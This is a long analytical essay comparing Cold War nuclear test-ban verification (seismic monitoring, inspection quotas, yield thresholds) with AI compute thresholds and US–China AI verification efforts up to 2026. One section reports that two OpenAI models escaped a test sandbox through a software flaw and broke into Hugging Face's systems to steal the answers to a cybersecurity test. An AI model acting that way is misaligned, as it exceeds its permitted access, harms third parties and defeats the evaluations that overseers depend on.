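The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the purpose of the Geneva experts' report before the experts had met. In April 1958 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales explain that the Soviets took this to mean a treaty was certain to follow, whereas the Americans wanted the experts to find out whether one was feasible. Later that year the Soviet Union introduced a draft treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' recommended network to check compliance, although the recommendation was based on one explosion.

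For most of 1959, the Soviets refused to discuss the Hardtack II data on the grounds that the seismographs were not the ones specified in the experts' report. Barth writes that even after they relented, Fedorov regarded the report's conclusions as scientific facts and the new American findings as mere "views".

Once a text specifies an instrument, people can argue about the text instead of the measurements. The Americans did so too, and their answers were inconsistent. At various times they said that their Benioff seismographs had outperformed the specified equipment in a study of small chemical explosions, that the Benioff met the specification, and that no seismograph met it. Fedorov remarked that the Bible "was subject to many interpretations" but that the joint report was not. The dispute was also partly scientific. Ivan Pasechnik, a Soviet specialist, tried to show that the Benioff distorted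 seismic signals, and Harold Brown replied that the standard Soviet instrument was worse. Neither argument settled whether the new magnitudes were right.

The text was probably not the main obstacle, though. Fedorov was trying to save the technical basis for a treaty his government wanted, so he had reason to resist the new data even without a specification to cite. The specification gave Soviet diplomats a respectable reason to delay for ten months, but the Soviets abandoned the report when it stopped being useful to them. By March 1962 they were arguing that each country's own instruments were enough to monitor a ban, which would have made the experts' network unnecessary.

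### Black boxes

Scientists at the Pugwash meeting in September 1962 suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations, and the idea reached the Soviet and American leaders within weeks. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about it on 28 September, before the Cuban missile crisis, and mentioned two or three stations. In his reply, the *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy welcomed the idea but said his scientists thought many more stations would be needed, along with a modest number of inspections.

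The governments wanted the black boxes for different purposes. In November the Soviet Union proposed them as a replacement for both foreign-supervised stations and on-site inspections, while Britain and the United States saw them as a supplement. A British minister told Parliament in December that unmanned stations could not identify every seismic event, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962). The FAS Newsletter's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963) summarised testimony to Congress in which witnesses described the boxes as large underground vaults, sealed between visits by international staff. The witnesses estimated that the data would improve identification by 15 to 60 percent.

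Accounts of whose idea it was also differed. In the autumn, Kennedy particularly credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. In December, Khrushchev called it a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy replied in the *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. The idea's unofficial status had made it easy to raise, and also easy for Washington to disown once Moscow had attached a number to it.

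The technical details turned out to be flexible. Kennedy complained that the three sites the Soviets had suggested lay outside the main earthquake zones, where the stations would help to detect events but do less to identify them. In January the Soviets agreed to move two of the three, one from Kokchetav to Samarkand and the other from Yakutsk to Seymchan. They then supplied measurements of background noise at all three sites, but would not add a fourth site.

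### Three versus seven

Accounts of the deadlock often say that the Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven, but they differ on what was being counted. Richards and Zavales apply the numbers to automatic stations and Daley applies them to inspections, and each is right for a slightly different date.

| Date | Automatic stations in the Soviet Union | Inspections there each year |
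|---|---|---|
| March 1961 | Not yet proposed | US 20, Soviet Union 3 |
| November 1962 | US wanted 8 to 10 staffed stations instead, Soviet Union offered 2 or 3 automatic ones | US 8 to 10, Soviet Union 2 or 3 |
| 31 January 1963 | US 10, perhaps 7; Soviet Union 3 | US 8 to 10, Soviet Union 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Difference "fairly narrow" | US 7, Soviet Union 3 |

The January figures for stations come from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 31*. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said the United States might be able to manage with seven stations if it knew more about the Soviet Union's own seismic network. The April figures come from a joint letter to Khrushchev from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). By then the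 argument was mainly about inspections.

#### Where the numbers came from

The American number of inspections began as a rough calculation. Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained it in a letter that the State Department filed as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had estimated no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, and American scientists up to 100, which would mean 20.

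Better seismic data at first reduced the number of inspections the United States requested. In February 1963 Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), and a fifth of that is the eight to ten inspections the United States was then requesting. But the same ratio doesn't explain the later request for seven. Witnesses told Congress in March that, without data from the black boxes or other extra stations, about 75 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 would remain unidentified, and a fifth of 75 is 15. Officials said that intelligence and geography could show that some of those events were not suspicious, and Foster thought intelligence might eliminate as many as half. By this stage the number depended heavily on judgement. Daley's claim that neither number came from technical experts is therefore slightly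 overstated, since the American number at first followed the seismic data.

The number of inspections the Soviet Union offered had nothing to do with earthquakes, so a discovery about earthquakes could not change it. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections in 1961, withdrew the offer that November and returned to two or three in December 1962. Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that he still considered inspections unnecessary and had accepted a few only for the sake of an agreement.

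A misunderstanding made the number harder to change. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections a year would be enough, which would have meant that the Soviet offer already met the American request. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. He wrote his account more than three months later, after Kuznetsov had repeated the claim at Geneva, so it is not a neutral record. But he had brought a State Department colleague to the conversation and had reported it to Washington. Dean also recalled Kuznetsov reminding him of his earlier reference to a "small" number, which each side could interpret as it liked.

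#### Why neither side moved further

Kennedy and Macmillan wrote in their joint letter that each government feared "surrendering some point of substance without obtaining a final agreement". They mentioned that neutral countries had suggested one way round this, a quota covering several years, which inspectors could draw on more flexibly than an annual one. The Soviets also wanted to settle the quota before the details, while the West wanted to know how inspections would work before agreeing on how many there would be.

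The American government had already found that lowering a public number draws criticism even when the data justify it. Senator Thomas Dodd complained that years of concessions had left the proposed inspection system hollow, and dismissed the improvements in seismology as irrelevant. The Harvard Crimson's student editorial *Towards a Test Ban* argued instead that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted it needed very few. Both treated the lower number as an admission, although most of the reduction since 1961 followed from better seismic data.

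The gap between three and seven inspections was not the only obstacle to a treaty. The governments also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, and the Americans were now asking for 700 to 800 square kilometres after once accepting 200 to 500. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even with a number the Soviets could accept. When the Soviets ended the private talks in January, American officials believed they still wanted a treaty. According to a briefing note in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviets hoped to get better terms by moving to a larger forum.

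The black boxes had little effect on the terms of the treaty the governments signed that summer. It contains no monitoring provisions and does not cover underground tests, which the boxes were meant to monitor. British Pugwash (2025) nevertheless credits the London meeting and the discussions that followed with influencing the treaty, and they may have improved relations.

### The magnitude 4.75 threshold

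In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, and to lower that limit as monitoring improved. The Soviet Union accepted the figure in March, on condition that all three countries also temporarily suspended smaller tests.

A seismologist can measure magnitude directly, but here it was only a proxy for yield. To find the yield that a magnitude stands for, one rearranges the formula that connects the two. With the formula American scientists were apparently using, m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, the calculation is

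log Y = (4.75 − 3.9) ÷ (2/3) = 1.275

so Y is about 19 kilotons. Later data gave very different answers for the same magnitude.

| Basis | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate at the time | m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | About 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | A little over 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, published 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

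If the limit had become law, American weapons designers could have tested bombs about four times as powerful as Soviet designers could, even though the rule looked equal. Soviet negotiators accepted the limit without knowing this because their country had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground. An early hint of the difference came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would produce in Nevada. Albert Latter said he did not accept this because the Soviets had given no confirming details, but by modern estimates their report was about right.

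A limit of 19 kilotons would have treated both countries equally, but an analyst using the old formula would have reported a permitted 19-kiloton Soviet test as a flagrant violation. An explosion of that size at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 5.4, which the old formula converts to more than 180 kilotons.

The 4.75 limit did not last long enough to do any harm. Kennedy's negotiators kept it in their proposal of March 1961, offered that August to give it up in return for more control posts or inspections, and dropped it in the spring of 1962, partly because magnitudes were hard to determine. Monitoring was also improving. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) reports a technical meeting in March 1962 at which American and British experts agreed that Western stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect events there of magnitude 4.75 or slightly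 less. They thought 4.2 was a reasonable goal for 1965.

This is good evidence that a number does not always become permanent once negotiators have named it. But the limit was unusually easy to drop because it had never entered into force and the Soviet Union had always said it preferred a complete ban. By contrast, the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 became part of a signed treaty. After 16 years of argument about whether anyone could verify it, the governments rewrote the verification rules but kept the number.

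### Compute thresholds in law

Compute thresholds for AI are proxies in the same way. They use the number of operations in a training run, which a regulator can count, as a stand-in for what the finished model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

Governments have already put such thresholds into law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. American rules on investment in foreign AI companies also use training compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

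California used the same number, 10²⁶, in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, eight months after the federal order that introduced the number was revoked. California's legislators made one improvement, which was to count computation used to modify a model after its original training.

Some kinds of law make a number harder to change than others. A president could remove the US federal figure by signing an order. Under the California law, a state agency recommends updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. The European Commission has more freedom, because it can change the EU's figure without the full approval of the European Parliament.

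The Commission does not seem to have used its freedom to change the threshold. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Lawmakers also amended the act during the year, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Beyond Training* (2026), from September, still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force. That may be inertia, or the Commission may think the number is still right.

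Proposals for international AI agreements have not yet converged on a limit for training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which leave the limit open. The other four would prohibit training above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or, in two cases, 10²⁷ operations, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

### How efficiency gains weaken a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a model takes C₀ operations to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same capability needs

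C = C₀ / gᵗ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six for g, based on research from 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Three is therefore a reasonable round number for g.

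Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train in December 2026, and that a treaty prohibits any larger training run. The table shows what the same capability would require three years later. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about H100 chips, under which the original run needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after three years | H100s for a 100-day run |
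|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 29 |

At the middle rate of three, the run needs only 1/27 of the computation that would break the treaty, and fits in a cluster that inspectors would struggle to find. Developers who obey the treaty also gain, because a legal run of just under 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, more than even the highest limit in the proposals.

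The estimates vary widely. The tenfold figure is the median from one method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. Individual reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, a single H100 could complete the run in about two weeks by the end of 2029.

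*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table in particular. It found that efficiency gains were far greater for large runs than for small ones. Over a decade, the improvement for very small runs, of around 10¹⁶ operations, may have been only 20-fold, compared with thousands for the largest. Most of the progress it measured came from the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress may therefore be slow for years and then jump, and someone with a few dozen chips may not get the full benefit of methods developed on many thousands. A regulator who cut the threshold by the same factor every year would sometimes cut too much and sometimes too little.

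A fixed threshold can also become too broad over time. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest training runs in three years will use about 125 times as much computation as today's, and a threshold that once covered only the most advanced models will cover many ordinary ones. Regulators could then be supervising a growing number of unremarkable models while missing small, efficient ones that are more dangerous.

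### Computation after training

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers a question. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more computation to answer. The second model would fall well below the training thresholds in the revoked American order and the EU act, neither of which attaches any duty to computation used in answering.

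*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two more gaps. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, which takes much less computation than building the same abilities from scratch. They can also fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the computation used in its original training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests also counting the computation a model uses to answer questions, which seems sensible but is hard to turn into a legal threshold. A developer can add up the operations in a training run once it ends. But people can go on using the finished model for years, on other companies' chips, and anyone with a copy can later decide to run it ten times as long on each question. A total for one difficult question might be more useful than an overall total, but verifiers would need to see how people were using the model.

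Some verification mechanisms would build the old distinction between training models and running them into hardware. For instance, the plan to put slow links between small groups of chips is designed to leave each group able to run finished models. If running them became the main danger, governments would have to change the wiring as well as the number in the treaty.

### The case for a crude line

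The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends thresholds but concedes that compute is an indirect measure of risk and that better methods would soon make any fixed number outdated. It recommends a threshold because compute is objective and lets regulators act early, and says regulators should be able to revise the number quickly.

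This defence is strongest on the case for acting early, because developers can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. Daley adds that a large run needs chips, power and coordination, so it leaves evidence while it is under way. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what governments care about, but it would depend on tests that cannot yet show that a model lacks an ability.

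How imprecise a threshold can be also depends on what happens to developers who cross it. Under the EU act, they take on extra duties, so a badly placed threshold wastes some effort or leaves some models without scrutiny. It would do more harm in a treaty that banned all training above the threshold, because the treaty would stop harmless work above it and permit dangerous work below it. Daley's proposal, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other, is closer to the EU act and could give useful warning for several years even with an imperfect threshold.

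There are also limits to how far a threshold can be revised. *The Closing Window* argues that governments will have to lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before then, each reduction would extend the rules to smaller clusters, which are harder to find. A legislature can lower the threshold quickly, but the verification system has to be able to detect training runs of the new size.

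For a national regulator, an outdated threshold that it can revise is still better than none, because it at least identifies the largest developers and requires them to provide information. A threshold in a treaty is harder to revise. Unless the two governments had agreed in advance how to adjust it, both would have to consent to each reduction, and the one with the more efficient algorithms would gain by leaving it unchanged.

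## How early proposals steer research and official attention

Early proposals can embarrass the scientists who make them and leave governments with numbers that are hard to change. Supporters think these costs are worth paying because the proposals also bring about the work that makes verification possible. Their argument has three premises:

1. When scientists name a verification goal, funders pay for different research and officials discuss different things.
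2. Nobody would do that work in time without the push.
3. The results arrive while governments can still reach an agreement.

If any of these is false, the argument is much weaker. For example, an intelligence agency might have paid for the same research anyway, or the research might succeed ten years after the talks collapse. Seismology is the best test, because historians can now see what the funding produced and when. The AI proposals are too recent for a full test, but the order of events in 2026 already rules out some claims about their influence.

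### Solutions waiting for an opening

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of how ideas reach governments. It draws largely on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon found that specialists work on their favourite solutions for years before anyone in power wants them, and that officials seldom notice a problem and then commission a solution. Meanwhile, public attention moves from one problem to another, and elections change what politicians will consider. Occasionally a crisis or a new government opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and people who already have a solution attach it to the current problem. Windows close quickly, so anyone who starts designing a solution after one opens will probably miss the chance.

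Kingdon also described a long period of "softening up", in which advocates use papers, speeches and hearings to make an unfamiliar idea seem normal. All this favours proposing verification early. But he thought that specialists discard many ideas before politicians see them, and that one of their tests is whether an idea would work in practice. An immature mechanism may fail that test. His theory therefore supports starting the research early more than it supports showing politicians unfinished results.

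In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control back to a group of American strategists and scientists, including Thomas Schelling, who worked out around 1960 why two enemies might both gain from limiting their weapons. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so the group had to rely on theory. Some members joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and others discussed their ideas with Soviet scientists at meetings such as Pugwash. Adler argued that these ideas eventually shaped the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

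If Adler is right, experts can change what governments want as well as supply what they ask for. But the process took about twelve years, and he chose a case that ended in a treaty. Other groups of experts have presumably pressed ideas on governments for just as long without success. Measuring how much difference a proposal made requires budgets and dates, and both are available for seismology.

### The Berkner panel's research programme

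Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support, according to Richards and Zavales. A few tens of institutions worldwide practised it. Their data were mostly paper records that outsiders rarely saw, and no instrument could record both strong and weak signals.

The panel that Lloyd Berkner chaired in early 1959 had the job of improving the Geneva system. Besides larger groups of seismographs and unmanned stations, its members recommended a programme of basic research:

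- Between 100 and 200 of the world's existing seismic stations should get modern instruments as soon as possible.
- Researchers should try putting seismometers in deep boreholes and using computers to reconstruct the shape of seismic waves.
- The government should set off a series of chemical explosions, and some nuclear ones, to study their signals.

The panel estimated that the improvements would cost about $18 million a year, plus $12 million a year for two years for the nuclear explosions. Congress funded seismology at roughly the recommended level, but not the explosions. The $18 million was about 26 times what the field had been getting. The real increase was probably smaller, because the earlier figure covers only pure seismology and seems to leave out the monitoring that the US Air Force was already doing, but few research fields have ever grown so fast.

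#### Project VELA

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the programme under the name Project VELA. It began in 1959, the year of the panel's report, and by 1960 its managers had detailed plans to measure how well seismologists could detect and identify explosions.

The plans included small nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union objected that American weapons designers could learn from them. The suspicion was reasonable, since the Defense Department did intend to study weapons effects in the same experiments. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, so the United States carried out the chemical explosions and postponed the nuclear ones indefinitely. Even research into verification can lead a treaty partner to suspect that it is a cover for something else.

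#### The worldwide network

As part of VELA, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. It soon had about 125 stations, most outside the United States. All recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format, so seismologists could compare readings from different continents. The network recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, and its data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics later in the decade.

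The United States also decided to build seven small groups of seismographs on its own territory, following the Geneva experts' recommendations. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of about magnitude 4 from more than 3,200 kilometres away. At the time, American scientists thought they could reliably identify only events at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. So parts of the Geneva system's design were useful as research equipment, although nobody built the system itself.

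### What the research achieved

By 1962 VELA was producing results that mattered to the negotiators. Earlier estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from two years, 1932 and 1936, and better data cut the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 by more than two thirds. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against the background noise. Researchers also got useful readings from the ocean floor.

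Some findings were less welcome. An explosion in loose sediment gave a signal only a seventh as strong as one in the volcanic rock where the United States had done its earlier underground tests, and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. A country could use loose sediment to hide a test, although the explosion would probably leave a visible hollow at the surface. Signal strength also varied with the direction the waves travelled.

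The most important advance was learning to identify explosions reliably by comparing P-waves with surface waves, as described earlier. In 1963, James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the other waves they measured were the same size, most of the earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion.

Seismologists could then compare each event's P-wave magnitude with its surface-wave magnitude. An American explosion in the Aleutian Islands of Alaska had a surface-wave magnitude of only 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong P-waves would have been expected to reach about 6.1. The explosion's surface waves were therefore about 160 times weaker. That gap was extreme. A 1971 study of Nevada found an average gap of 0.8 in magnitude, or about a factor of six, but the method still worked for events below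 magnitude 4.

With records from the worldwide network, seismologists could rule out 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or above because they had happened more than 30 kilometres underground or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. They could identify the rest by comparing the two magnitudes. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although detecting events in Europe and Asia would have required more stations.

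### How much credit the Geneva plan deserves

The Geneva plan attracted this money partly because it looked inadequate. Hardtack II and the theory of decoupling had raised doubts about it, which led Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, to appoint the Berkner panel. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to learn about each other's underground tests, with or without a treaty. The seven American stations served both purposes, since engineers followed the recommendations of an international conference on a test ban and the government wanted to use the stations to watch Soviet tests.

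The experts' proposal helped bring about the funding for seismology, although the motives for that funding were arguably embarrassment and espionage. The embarrassment was over the network the experts had proposed, and the panel's job was to repair that network. Without the 1958 proposal, the United States would probably have invested in seismology anyway once the Soviet Union began testing underground, in October 1961. On that assumption, the proposal brought the work forward by two or three years. The difference could be larger, because the test-ban talks were part of the reason for the underground tests. Once the 1963 treaty had prohibited tests everywhere else, the Soviet Union could only test underground, and American intelligence agencies had much more to monitor.

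That treaty also created a demand for better monitoring more directly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, would support it only with four safeguards, one of which was improving the country's ability to detect violations. Richards and Zavales say that the great improvements came from monitoring actual underground tests after 1963, not from the earlier negotiations. A partial agreement with no verification system therefore led to better verification, although people usually argue that better verification will make an agreement possible.

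#### Too late for 1963

The results from VELA affected the talks before they ended, giving the United States enough confidence to propose the comprehensive treaty of August 1962 and to ask for fewer than the 12 to 20 inspections it had previously wanted. This was three and a half years after the Berkner panel's report, which is quick for a research programme that had to install instruments around the world.

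The method that would have removed most of the need for inspections came too late. Brune and colleagues published their comparison of surface waves the same year the three governments signed the limited treaty, and turning such findings into a routine test took several more years. Even if seismologists had worked faster, some officials would have found other objections. In August 1962 an American panel under Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions in volcanic rock down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze said tests below that limit would still let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons design.

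The third premise, that the results arrive in time, is therefore false for the 1963 treaty, but it holds up better over a longer period. Governments briefly took up a complete ban again in the late 1970s and negotiated one between 1994 and 1996. By then seismologists had decades of data and a method that worked, so in Kingdon's terms they were ready for this policy window after missing the one thirty years earlier. The monitoring system for the 1996 treaty includes 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. The total of 170 happens to match the upper end of the number of land posts the experts recommended in 1958. The primary stations can locate events in Europe, Asia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25.

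### Calls for AI verification since 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang and colleagues, gave an early list of ways to check claims about AI. It dealt mostly with developers' claims about their own systems, such as a company's claim that it protects users' privacy. To let outsiders test such claims, it suggested outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, secure hardware and more precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. It also asked governments to pay for more computing power for university researchers, who could then check the industry's work.

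Later calls dealt more with governments. The table omits most of what each group said and focuses on the parts relevant to verification. IDAIS is the series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists described earlier.

| Date | Call | What its signatories or authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | Tools for checking developers' claims, and public money for academic computing power |
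| October 2023 | IDAIS, near Oxford | At least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, with public funding in the same proportion |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines for AI, and ways of measuring whether a system is close to crossing one |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Research on techniques for verifying safety claims, paid for by dedicated global funds |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | International red lines that others can verify |
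| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | American support for an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI research |

Of these, the Venice statement is the most like the Berkner panel's report. The Venice scientists treated verification as a separate field of research and said governments, philanthropists and companies should pay for it. They wanted this funding to grow to a significant share of all spending on AI research. But the Berkner panel had proposed an annual budget to the American government for a programme it could start at once, whereas the Venice group needed several governments and private donors to set up something new together.

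#### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has more influential signatories than most such statements. The 1,171 employees of leading AI companies listed on its website include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

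The statement does not contain the word "verification". The requested tools would have to include it, because companies and countries could hardly slow down together without some way to check on one another. But an official could satisfy the request with a programme that had little to do with checking compliance. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause and were asking for the option of one.

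John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that is close to Kingdon's idea of softening up. He said the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. Many signatories may already have thought so privately, but once they have said it in public, companies and officials take less of a risk when they suggest coordination. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

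### What followed the calls

It is unclear how much money has gone to AI verification because of these statements. Amodo and Lucid Computing have started pilots, and the institute that will test Lucid's system receives government funding, so there is some public support. That does not show that the scientists' statements in Venice led anyone to fund the work. The link is much easier to establish for seismology, because the panel named a sum and the government then spent it.

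It is easier to see what the American government has done about advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes two programmes that test models:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. It does this in a Top Secret environment.
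- An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it, but they don't have to.

Both are about what a model can do, so neither would show whether another country had kept to a limit on training. They also grew out of the government's own worries about nuclear proliferation and cyberattacks, much as American spending on seismology was largely driven by the wish to monitor Soviet nuclear tests. Some of the expertise could carry over to an agreement, and the Asia Society analysts think the executive order could eventually inform talks with China. But the government plans to keep its cyber benchmark secret because the details might reveal what American agencies can do, so Chinese scientists could not check the results. The worldwide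 seismograph network did not have this problem, since most of its stations were outside the United States and scientists everywhere could use the records.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience of testing models than any other body, but it has no power to stop a release, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it test their models only voluntarily. The White House forced out its new director in April 2026, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. Analysts call this an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that decisions about the models are made by people who cannot test them rather than by those who understand them. They find a similar gap in China. A proposal can therefore win over the experts in a government without reaching anyone who controls a budget.

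#### The July security breach

Events may have drawn more attention to AI risks than any statement did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

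*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, soon after this disclosure, and Nolan reports that the breach seems to have caused widespread alarm in AI companies. But the statement's wording suggests that the idea came from an older source. In June, before the disclosure, Anthropic had argued in published research that its models already wrote most of its code and that the world lacked the tools to pace the acceleration deliberately. The July statement makes the same point in nearly the same terms. Most likely the idea was already circulating and the breach made more people willing to sign, which is how Kingdon would expect an event to affect an existing proposal.

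Unease that summer had other sources too. The government had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks under export controls and had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. Employees who disliked such unpredictable decisions might have preferred an agreed international process, whatever they thought about runaway AI. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people probably felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

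### The US–China talks of 2026

The official talks between the United States and China are the best place to look for an effect on government attention. *Pacing the Frontier* could not have caused them, because the two countries agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the statement came out. Older proposals could have had some influence, because the IDAIS scientists had been meeting Chinese officials since 2024. The talks also had an official precedent in Geneva, where American and Chinese diplomats discussed AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president.

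Washington also had its own reasons for talking. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, said the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The desire to learn about a rival also helped seismology get funding in the 1960s. This motive can win support for a programme at home, but it gives the other side a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

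#### What the two governments agreed

China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of new AI restrictions at the time. The US proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

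Trump and Xi approved the idea when they met at the White House later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements. Both mention a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government used "AI". The Americans said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" and the Chinese said "in November 2026". These differences are small, but the governments would have to agree on much finer points of wording before they could define a violation.

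On 10 November US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

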